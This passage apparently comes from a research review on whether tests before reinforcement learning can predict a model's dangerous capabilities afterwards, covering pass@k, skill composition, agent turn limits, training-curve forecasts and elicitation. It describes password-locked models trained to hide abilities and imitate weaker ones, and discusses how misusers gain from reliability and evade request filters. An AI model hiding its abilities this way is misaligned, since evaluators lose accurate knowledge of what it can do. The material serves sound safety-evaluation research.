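| 3 | Near zero | About 30% |
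| 4 | Near zero | About 15% |

A model that practised only on pairs of functions could solve some problems with three or four. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15% of new pairs and at most 2.6% of problems with three functions.

Yuan and colleagues found both sharpening and expansion in the same model. Its lead over the earlier model shrank as k grew on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five functions it grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024. A benchmark of mostly easier problems could therefore show sharpening but miss the expansion on the hardest ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the earlier negative results.

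The skill of combining also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number using a given set of numbers. RL on string problems raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. This worked only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown. Harmless RL might likewise help a model combine hazardous knowledge it already has, but string puzzles alone are not enough evidence to conclude that.

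In other experiments too, practising skills separately was usually not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on individual mathematics skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed when a problem required two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded the models for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports that explanation. It reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills improves performance on combined tasks much less reliably.

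*Composition-RL* (2026) extends the idea to larger models and ordinary problems. With ordinary RL, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on chains of three problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 58%. With training on pairs of linked problems, the scores were 69% and 78%. But these are averages over eight attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the models could already solve the chains occasionally.

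Researchers disagree about how much the model must be able to do before RL starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts when SFT had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. Their Llama model may have started RL already knowing something about nested functions from the computer code in its pretraining.

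Some early success seems necessary for RL to work. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model trained by RL directly on problems with four nested string functions. Correct attempts were so rare that accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised practice on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL with half the training budget then raised it to about 50%. This is roughly what one would expect from the base model barrier.

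RL also seems better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. RL raised its success rate on new combinations of familiar features from near zero to 60–70%, but the rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

### What a test before RL can rule out

If RL only makes rare successes more reliable, an evaluator could measure the base model's pass@256 on a set of dangerous tasks and expect the final model's pass@1 to stay below it. This upper limit would usually be far too high. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A developer relying on this limit would seldom underestimate a model but would often prepare for abilities that never became reliable.

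A model that scores zero on a test might still succeed occasionally. If it fails a task 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 1,000 attempts 5% of the time. Xiaomi's MiMo models each made roughly 30,000 attempts at cybersecurity tasks during RL. At a success rate of 0.3%, that would produce about 90 successes for training to reinforce. To rule out successes that might occur during a long RL run, an evaluator may need nearly as many attempts as the run itself.

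Few tests of dangerous capabilities allow sampling on that scale. An expert can't read thousands of laboratory plans, though a program can check that many attempts to crash a piece of software. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score but useless at large k, because a model guessing among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

If RL expands a model's abilities, even perfect sampling before RL can't set an upper limit on what the model will do afterwards. On the string problems with five functions, the earlier model's pass@1024 was about 25 points too low. Training on a stronger model's outputs can also take a model past that limit, and a test before RL can't account for what the model will learn this way. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at both small and large k.

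An evaluator can still test for the component skills that a dangerous capability requires. A checkpoint might be able to find a software flaw, write code that exploits it and move through a network, but fail whenever it has to do all three. If the coming RL will reward long tasks that combine skills, the experiments by Yuan and colleagues are a reason to treat the whole attack as something the model might learn. The failure would be more reassuring if the model also lacked one of the component skills and the remaining training was unlikely to teach it.

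### Does it matter if RL only makes a model more reliable?

Whether a misuser gains from greater reliability depends mainly on whether they can recognise a correct answer and are able to keep trying. If the earlier model could already produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, someone who could do both might have obtained it by asking a thousand times. Yue and colleagues' pass@k results don't measure this practical difference, because they used pass@k to explore the limits of what a model can do.

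The average cost of one success is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / (chance of success).

Suppose RL raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 50%, so the average number of attempts needed falls from 1,000 to 2. If an attempt and an automatic check together cost 10 cents, the average cost of a success falls from $100 to 20 cents, and neither sum would stop a serious attacker. If each check is a laboratory experiment that costs $1,000 and takes a week, the gain in reliability makes an impractical project feasible. The average cost falls from $1 million to $2,000, and the average time falls from 19 years to two weeks if the experiments are done one after another.

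A novice who can't check a model's answers may be no better off with a thousand different protocols, one of which works. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the correct one is rare. An expert might be able to pick out the working one, so sharpening helps novices more than experts. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with a basic technical background, so RL could push a model past it without adding any knowledge that an expert couldn't already have extracted.

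Reliability matters even more when a plan has many steps and nobody can check it until the end. If each of 20 steps is right 90% of the time, the whole plan works 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it works 82% of the time.

Failed attempts can also expose a misuser. An attack on a live network may alert its owners, and a company that offers a model as a service can watch for suspicious requests. If a filter has a 1% chance of catching each request, it will almost certainly catch someone who makes a thousand, but only about 2% of those who need two.

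These obstacles mostly disappear when an attacker has a copy of the target software and an open-weight model. They can run the model privately, test each attempt automatically and keep going for as long as they can pay for the computing. In their hands, the model may be dangerous before RL makes it reliable. The base model could even be more useful to them than the RL-trained version, since Yue and colleagues found that base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. A developer that publishes both versions would therefore need to test both.

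## Do skills at long, tool-using tasks appear only after reinforcement learning?

Most of these skills can appear before reinforcement learning (RL). Models can already call tools, write working commands and finish some long tasks, and they can improve a great deal by imitating good examples. RL seems to help most when a task takes many steps and the agent has to recover from its own mistakes. In experiments with small models, RL has also let agents solve tasks that the model failed in dozens of attempts before RL.

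### Why more attempts can't always replace more steps

A mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model that fails can start again. Agents often have to gather information as they go. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent looks up the film to get the director's name, then searches for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent could make a thousand attempts and never get to search for the director, because finding the name uses up the search.

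An evaluator therefore has to set both how many attempts an agent gets and how long each one can be. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, combined these two limits in a measure called PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T interactions with the environment. When T is zero, the agent has no tools and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

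The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary post-training. The first was the original, which the paper calls the base model. The second was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 200 example solutions, and the third with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 200 problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The problems came from HotPotQA, a set of factual questions that draw on more than one article. The agents' only tool searched ten paragraphs per question and returned the best match.

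Each version then made 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many questions out of 100 each version solved at least once.

| Type of question | Base model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
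| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On chained searches, the RL agent also solved 9 questions that the SFT agent never solved, and failed only 1 that the SFT agent solved. With a single attempt, the RL agent was slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), but it matched the base model at about four attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse in mathematics, where the RL model led with few attempts and the base model caught up with more.

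### How much can a handful of questions show?

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do, but their comparison with the base model depends on six questions, which split 5 to 1. If RL made no difference, each question would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time (exact two-sided sign test). For the 9-to-1 split in the comparison with SFT, the figure is 2%. So there is fairly good evidence that this model could solve more after RL than after SFT, but only weak evidence that RL took it beyond what the base model could do.

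The two types of search question produced the same 5-to-1 split. The combined split is 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But if the effect was equally large on both types, it is hard to support Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion was specific to chained searches.

Their results also show how much these counts vary by chance. The RL agent solved 80 chained questions with up to two searches, 78 with up to three and 81 with up to five, even though allowing more searches shouldn't reduce the number it can solve, since it doesn't have to use them. A checkpoint from step 850 of 1,000 solved 78, just one more than the base model. Another RL run, with a bonus for finding new combinations of paragraphs, gained 4 questions and lost 3, although a hardware conflict cut it short.

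Some of the five gains may also come from RL making rare successes more common, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues think RL mainly shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used.

More attempts also made up for the lack of a second search surprisingly often. With only one search per attempt, the base model solved 67 of the 100 chained questions within 64 attempts. This may be because the collection had only ten paragraphs, so a lucky query could find the second relevant paragraph directly.

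Still, the five questions that only the RL agent answered correctly suggest that RL improved a particular skill. In each case the base model found the right first paragraph but then repeated its first question, wrote too narrow a query or picked out the wrong name. The RL agent tended to copy the name straight from the paragraph and search for it.

SFT seems to have made the agent's searches less varied. The base model tried an average of 40 different search sequences per question, the RL agent 46 and the SFT agent 15. A developer who tests only the SFT checkpoint could therefore miss tasks that the model could solve both before SFT and after RL.

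### More tasks and more attempts

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, applied the same measure more widely. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing programs with test results after each version, querying databases, calling software tools and crossing a grid map without falling into a hole. With up to 128 attempts allowed, the RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the original models on all four, and on the command-line test Terminal-Bench. The result held for three RL algorithms.

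This is much better evidence than six questions, though 128 attempts are too few to rule out very rare successes before RL. All the models were also small.

RL's benefit depended on how many turns each attempt allowed. On the programming task, with eight attempts of up to ten turns each, RL raised the larger model's success rate from 56.8% to 66.5%. With a quarter as many turns, RL lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5%. An evaluator who used the shorter limit would have concluded that RL had made the agent worse. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the model scored 45.5% with the short limit and 66.8% with the full one, so the drop wasn't an inevitable result of RL.

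### How steady progress can look like a sudden new skill

Small improvements in per-step accuracy can produce large gains on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple case in which each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, which falls to one half at t = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

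| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 68 steps |

Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 95% adds only about 7 percentage points to the success rate on the 50-step task, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds about 53. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 5% chance of seeing any success when per-step reliability is 90%, a 55% chance when it is 95%, and is almost certain to see one when it is 99%. The agent may therefore appear to have acquired a new skill between two checkpoints when it has only become somewhat more reliable at each step.

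A small number of solved tasks can also make a skill appear to emerge. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), RL raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 0.0% to 2.2%, a gain of two tasks out of 89.

Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. Suppose 49 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time. The average reliability is about 98%, so the formula predicts a 35% success rate for the whole task, but the true rate is about 1%. In a dangerous project, the hard step might be the one that requires an expert, and a high average on the other steps would not show whether the model could do that step.

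Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. Models were less accurate at step 100 when the record contained more mistakes, and larger models had this problem too. The formula would therefore overestimate such a model's success on a long task if the evaluator measured p on the first few steps.

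Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering didn't have this problem. They stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, but Sinha and colleagues also suggest that the models may have approached each step afresh because they didn't see their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier history also helped models that answered without reasoning, so RL isn't the only way to avoid the problem.

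### Recovering from mistakes

The formula assumes that an agent never corrects an error. If it notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance of getting past a step rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × r.

An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first try has a 0.5% chance of finishing a 50-step task if it can't repair its errors. If it repairs 90% of them, it completes 99% of steps and its chance of finishing rises to 61%, even though it makes initial mistakes at the same rate.

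This agent will make about five errors in 50 steps, so it needs several extra turns to repair them. If the evaluator stops it after exactly 50 turns, it can finish only by making no mistakes, and the success rate goes back to 0.5%. This may be why Zhu and colleagues saw RL's advantage disappear when they allowed few turns.

The researchers tested recovery from errors directly with the 4-billion-parameter model. They put the original and RL-trained versions in the same situations partway through a task and sampled 16 possible next actions from each. The RL version's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% on the grid map. When they introduced an error just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

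The RL version was also more likely to complete a task after an error. It succeeded in 38.5% of programming cases, compared with 22.9% for the original model, and in 51.3% of grid-map cases, compared with 38.6%. But the errors were artificial: random wrong moves on the map, and code damaged by a smaller model in the programming task. An agent may find its own mistakes harder to notice than these.

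Zhu and colleagues also followed the programming agent during training. Its average reward for complete tasks rose by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.10. Scoring each step separately can reveal progress that a long test hides, but here it would have suggested that the agent was getting worse.

A possible reason is that RL made good sequences of actions more common without making each action unusual. On Terminal-Bench, the RL agent's individual actions were almost as likely under the original model as that model's own. But over a whole successful attempt, the RL model gave its own text a far higher probability than the original model did. Small increases in probability at each turn can add up until a sequence that was once very unlikely becomes routine. But the original model might have succeeded with a different sequence, so this calculation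 can't show that it was unable to do the task.

### Longer work with software

Results from larger models show how much agents can already do before RL on realistic tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to work at a command line, first with SFT and then with RL. The last row of the table gives the average score with partial credit, and the other rows give the percentage of tasks completed.

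| Test | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

RL raised scores much more than SFT did on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the two stages added about the same amount on the test with the longest tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL raised the share of medium-difficulty tasks the model completed from 58% to 78%, but the share of hard tasks only from 30% to 33%. The model may have lacked a skill the hard tasks required, or it may have run out of time.

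The agent's average number of turns per task rose from 31.5 after SFT to 94.4 after RL. But working for longer helps only if the agent can also work out what is wrong. On six tasks it failed, the agent took between 164 and 473 turns before timing out, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used between 6 and 40 on the same tasks.

The score rose unevenly during training. It reached 56.2% by step 10, stayed between 55% and 58% until step 60, then rose to 61.8% at step 70 and peaked at 64.0% at step 110. A developer who assumed that improvement had ended at the plateau would have missed about half the total gain from RL. Yang and colleagues found that scores from repeated tests of one checkpoint could differ by around three tasks, so the small changes during training mean little.

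Two of their other runs improved scores very little. One started from the original model and rewarded only complete success. Its score rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, still below the SFT model's. The other used GRPO and scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, about two points above the SFT checkpoint. The successful run gave credit for each check that the agent's work passed and used a second model to estimate how well an attempt was going. The runs differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but a developer who had seen only the two weaker runs might have concluded that the model had little left to gain.

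In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, from 47.4% to 65.0%. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 56.2% before RL. These scores are based on a single attempt at each task, so they can't show whether RL gave the model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

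In *SETA* (2026), RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.6% to 12%. Training on the same tasks raised the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score only from 40% to 43%, which is close to no change given the margin of 2.5 points either way. Its pass@5 rose from 54% to 58%. The weakest models don't always gain the most. In *Endless Terminals*, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 2.2% to 3.4%, a gain of one task. Another model, which had first been trained to imitate 15,000 worked examples, went from 1.1% to 6.7%.

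Imitation can produce large gains without any RL on the model itself. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), SFT on expert examples more than quadrupled two models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter agent that rose from 6.4% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified after learning from a stronger model. The paper's own agent reached 39.0% after fine-tuning and more than 100 rounds of RL. The two agents started from different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and the stronger model may itself have been through RL.

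The cybersecurity evidence is more limited and suggests gradual improvement. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), a small Llama model's success rate on cryptography challenges rose steadily from 10% to 30% during training. Xiaomi also saw steady gains on its in-house cyber test. Both developers trained their models on narrow tasks much like the test tasks, so these results may not apply to an attack with many different stages.

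### Which skills would an early test miss?

A test before RL is most likely to miss an agent's ability to recover from errors. For example, a checkpoint from before RL might find a flaw in a program, write an attack that crashes, and then repeat the same attack or give up. The evaluator would record a failure. After RL, the agent might read the error message, correct the attack and succeed, even if its first attempt is no better than before.

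Early tests will probably also miss a model's ability to keep making progress over many turns. This ability may barely show on short tasks or under a tight turn limit, and on long tasks an early checkpoint can score zero even though it already gets most steps right. Early tests could also underestimate how well the final agent will use one result to choose its next action. Zhai and colleagues' five questions fit that pattern, but they are too few to establish it.

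Early tests are less likely to miss the individual skills a task requires, such as knowing a command or calling a tool correctly, as long as the checkpoint can follow the test's format. Zhu and colleagues found little sign that RL improved ordinary single steps. Early tests can still miss a skill that the model lacks before RL and that the training tasks reward directly.

The gap will probably be largest where feedback is quick and mistakes are easy to undo, such as when an agent attacks its own copy of a program. On a live network or in a laboratory, getting better at recovering from errors helps much less than making fewer of them.

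## Can a test before reinforcement learning predict the result after it?

A test before reinforcement learning (RL) can often show whether a model already has some successes that RL can build on, but it predicts the size of the gain poorly. Forecasts are much more accurate once RL is under way, at least for tasks similar to the training tasks. Evaluators can also briefly train a checkpoint on the skill that worries them. This brings out abilities the model already has, but it is weaker evidence about which abilities a long RL run might add.

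The evidence comes from experiments in mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles, often with small models. None of these experiments forecast a dangerous capability, so a developer who uses their methods should expect larger errors than those reported.

### Testing the whole task and its parts

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes a protocol for testing a checkpoint before RL. The evaluator samples many complete solutions to each task and calculates pass@k for the largest k the budget allows. Reading some of the successful attempts helps show whether the model solved the task or guessed the answer.

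Next, the evaluator splits a known solution into the skills it requires and tests each one separately. The evaluator gives the model the intermediate result it needs and tells it which operation to perform, so the model doesn't have to plan. Qu takes the lowest of these scores as the overall measure, because one missing skill can block the whole solution.

The evaluator can also supply the beginning of a correct solution and measure how often the model finishes it. Suppose a model never completes a ten-step task alone, but finishes 5% of the time when it starts from step four and 70% when it starts from step seven. The main obstacle is then somewhere in steps four to six, and training that gets the model past them could have a large effect.

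If a model sometimes solves the whole task, RL can make its successes more common. If it passes every component test but never solves the whole task, it has trouble combining skills, and RL may or may not begin to improve it. If it also fails some component tests, it probably needs more mid-training or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. If it solves the whole task but fails component tests, Qu advises suspecting the tests, since the model may have found another way to reach the answer.

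Qu tested the measurements of whole tasks and components on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to change five-digit strings using two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, turning 12345 into 42345. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds.

Some copies of each model learned both operations separately through SFT, and some of these also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. Qu then had each copy attempt 150 new problems 64 times each, and trained it with 150 updates of the RL method GRPO. The scores after RL are averages over three runs.

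| Model | Combined examples in SFT | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
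| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% |

All nine copies could perform each operation on its own almost perfectly. Without combined examples, all three models failed every attempt at the new problems before RL. The two Qwen models stayed at zero after RL, but Gemma reached 48%.

Qu looked for the reason in Gemma's training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to get started. The evaluation had missed this because it used different problems.

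The evaluation could easily have missed this ability on similar problems. If Gemma solved each of those six prompts once, it succeeded 6 times in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts in the evaluation would fail 64% of the time. Qu would have needed about 64,000 attempts, or 426 per problem, for a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer who knows which tasks RL will use can reduce this risk by testing the model on those tasks as well as the evaluation's own.

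Still, a pass@64 of zero before RL usually predicted a score of zero after it. Qu also trained copies that had learned only one of the operations separately. Counting those, nine checkpoints had a pass@64 of zero, and eight of them still scored zero after RL. A longer RL run might have changed that.

Pass@k before RL, measured at a large k, was less useful as an upper limit on pass@1 after RL. All ten checkpoints that improved had a higher pass@1 after RL than their pass@64 before it. In ordinary mathematics, Yue and colleagues had found that trained models scored far below that limit. A mathematics benchmark mixes many kinds of problem, but Qu's problems are all alike, so a model that learns to solve one can probably solve most of the others.

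The component tests could also mislead. Three copies learned the second operation only from 300 combined examples. They succeeded at most 1% of the time when asked to perform it alone, but they could occasionally use it inside a complete solution, and RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. A failed component test therefore doesn't prove that a skill is missing. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that component scores improve on forecasts made from complete solutions alone.

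### Which tasks will improve?

An evaluator may want to know which tasks a model will get better at, since some matter more than others. Duan (2026) studied this in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, using 18 further-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Different groups had made most of these versions, nearly always with RL. Duan focused on competition mathematics problems that the original model had solved at least once but in fewer than 10% of its attempts, usually 256 per problem.

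Versions of the same model tended to improve on the same problems, even when different groups had trained them with different methods. Duan estimated from this agreement that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gains. But the two original models improved on largely different problems. The correlation between their gains was only 0.25 on problems that both could sometimes solve.

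The original model's success rate only weakly predicted gains, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29 for the two models. Duan also tried the probability the model assigned to a correct solution and how often a larger model solved the problem. The best signal or combination of signals explained 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains.

Results from another trained version of the same model predicted a new version's gains better than the combined signals did. For one model, the average correlation was 0.52, against 0.33 for the combined signals. For the other, it was 0.34 against 0.17. A developer who has already run RL on a base model can therefore use that run to forecast the next one. A new base model has no earlier run to use, and results from a different base model may be a poor substitute.

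Final accuracy was easier to predict than improvement. The early signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in accuracy after training, partly because problems that were easier before training tend to be easier afterwards. Capability thresholds concern the final level, so these more favourable figures are the relevant ones. But Duan left out problems that the original model never solved, so the figures don't cover dangerous tasks that look impossible before RL.

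### When a high score is a bad sign

Developers often run reinforcement learning (RL) on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint with the best scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama 3 models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

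One cause was repeating the same SFT examples, which kept raising scores after SFT but reduced how much the models gained from RL. For a Qwen3 model, more SFT lowered the final result, even though it had raised the score before RL well above the base model's. Selecting the shortest worked solutions had a similar effect. Models learned from them quickly but finished lower than models trained on a random selection.

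Kang and colleagues found two measures that predicted the final results better than the score before RL did, explaining up to 50 percentage points more of the variation. One was how well the model predicted the text of worked solutions it hadn't trained on, which gets worse when a model starts to memorise its examples. The other was pass@k at large k, which Bansal and colleagues had also found useful for ranking checkpoints.

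This is a problem for relative assessments. If a developer compares a new model with an older, safe one after SFT, the lower-scoring model could still become the more capable one after RL. Comparing pass@k at large k would reduce that risk, but only for tasks that a program can score with little compute.

### Extrapolating from the start of an RL run

A developer can learn more by starting RL and seeing how the score changes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the results:

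score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computation used for RL so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). If B is 2, it will score 28% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 40,000. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so a straight line through the early results would predict the later ones wrongly.

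The researchers tested the method by training an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours with ScaleRL, their own RL recipe. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 45,000.

The choice of curve made a big difference. A power law, which is usually fitted to pretraining, put the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling at 100% when fitted to almost the same data. The researchers generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores can rise quickly or stall for reasons that don't last, but including them in this run hardly changed the forecast.

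To check how much repeated runs can differ, the researchers trained three models with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points either way, and the researchers suggest allowing for an error of 2 points.

These conditions were unusually favourable. Each measurement used 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, which removes most of the random variation, and the problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The curve could predict the rest of the run only after between a third and a half of it was complete, so the forecast is made during RL, not before it.

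Training recipes that did well early sometimes finished behind slower ones. Allowing longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. Khatri and colleagues also found that one of their early recipes became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A developer can't safely use a curve from one recipe to predict the results of another, or keep using it after changing the recipe partway through training.

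### Does the curve work for other tasks?

A dangerous-capability evaluation will usually differ from the tasks that RL rewards, so scores on the two may not rise together. Khatri and colleagues found that in runs with few attempts per update, scores on other benchmarks stopped rising early while the score on problems like the training ones kept improving.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and another on both mathematics and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for programming and planning.

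They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both curves fit the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the other model levelled off as the S-shaped curve had predicted. An evaluator at step 200 would have had little basis for choosing between the curves, though the higher forecast is the more cautious choice for safety.

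Even the direction of change can be hard to predict on tasks outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training changed the performance of Qwen3 and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. Developers therefore need to track the dangerous-capability score itself during RL, because the general training curve may not reflect it.

A less selective test gave worse results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 150 RL runs from more than 20 public projects and showed forecasters the first 20% of each. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming the last observed value never changes. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. Claude Opus 5, which could also read each run's settings, description and code, scored 0.43.

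The same curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smoother curves from pretraining and fine-tuning. RL rewards are noisier, and a fifth of a run provides much less data than half. The public runs probably also varied more in quality than ScaleRL did. A developer with a well-tested recipe and a large evaluation can expect results closer to those of Khatri and colleagues.

Knowing the plan for the run helped. Without the description and code, Claude's score fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Evaluators inside a company can see what the remaining training will reward, which outsiders usually can't.

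Another method extrapolates the model's logits instead of its score. Logits are the numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the change in logits between two RL checkpoints in a straight line. With checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, for example, the forecast for step 400 is the logits at step 100 plus three times the change.

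On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the extrapolated model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.9% for the trained model. Across four mathematics and programming benchmarks, they averaged 46.7% and 44.8%. The extrapolation slightly overestimated performance, which is safer than underestimating it. An evaluator could test an extrapolated model for dangerous capabilities before the trained model exists, although nobody knows yet whether linear extrapolation would work for agents or for skills far from the training tasks.

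Researchers have begun to fit curves for agents too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for several model families, but it treats every success rate below 1% as 1%. That makes the curves easier to fit but hides the rare successes that a safety evaluator most wants to see.

### Light fine-tuning as a stand-in for RL

Before RL, an evaluator can briefly train a checkpoint on the dangerous task. This is a form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. If a little training produces a large improvement, a full RL run might well do the same.

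Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well elicitation brings out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. So that they would know what abilities were hidden, they trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

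A few good demonstrations were often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one was usually enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when they had different passwords.

Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models became better than Llama but often stayed far below their own hidden level, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. An evaluator without good demonstrations might therefore underestimate what the model can do.

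The researchers also tried methods that need only a way to recognise correct answers. In one, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best attempts, and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that almost never got the answer right, and so produced few correct answers to train on. Gemma and the Qwen models differed in much the same way in Qu's experiment.

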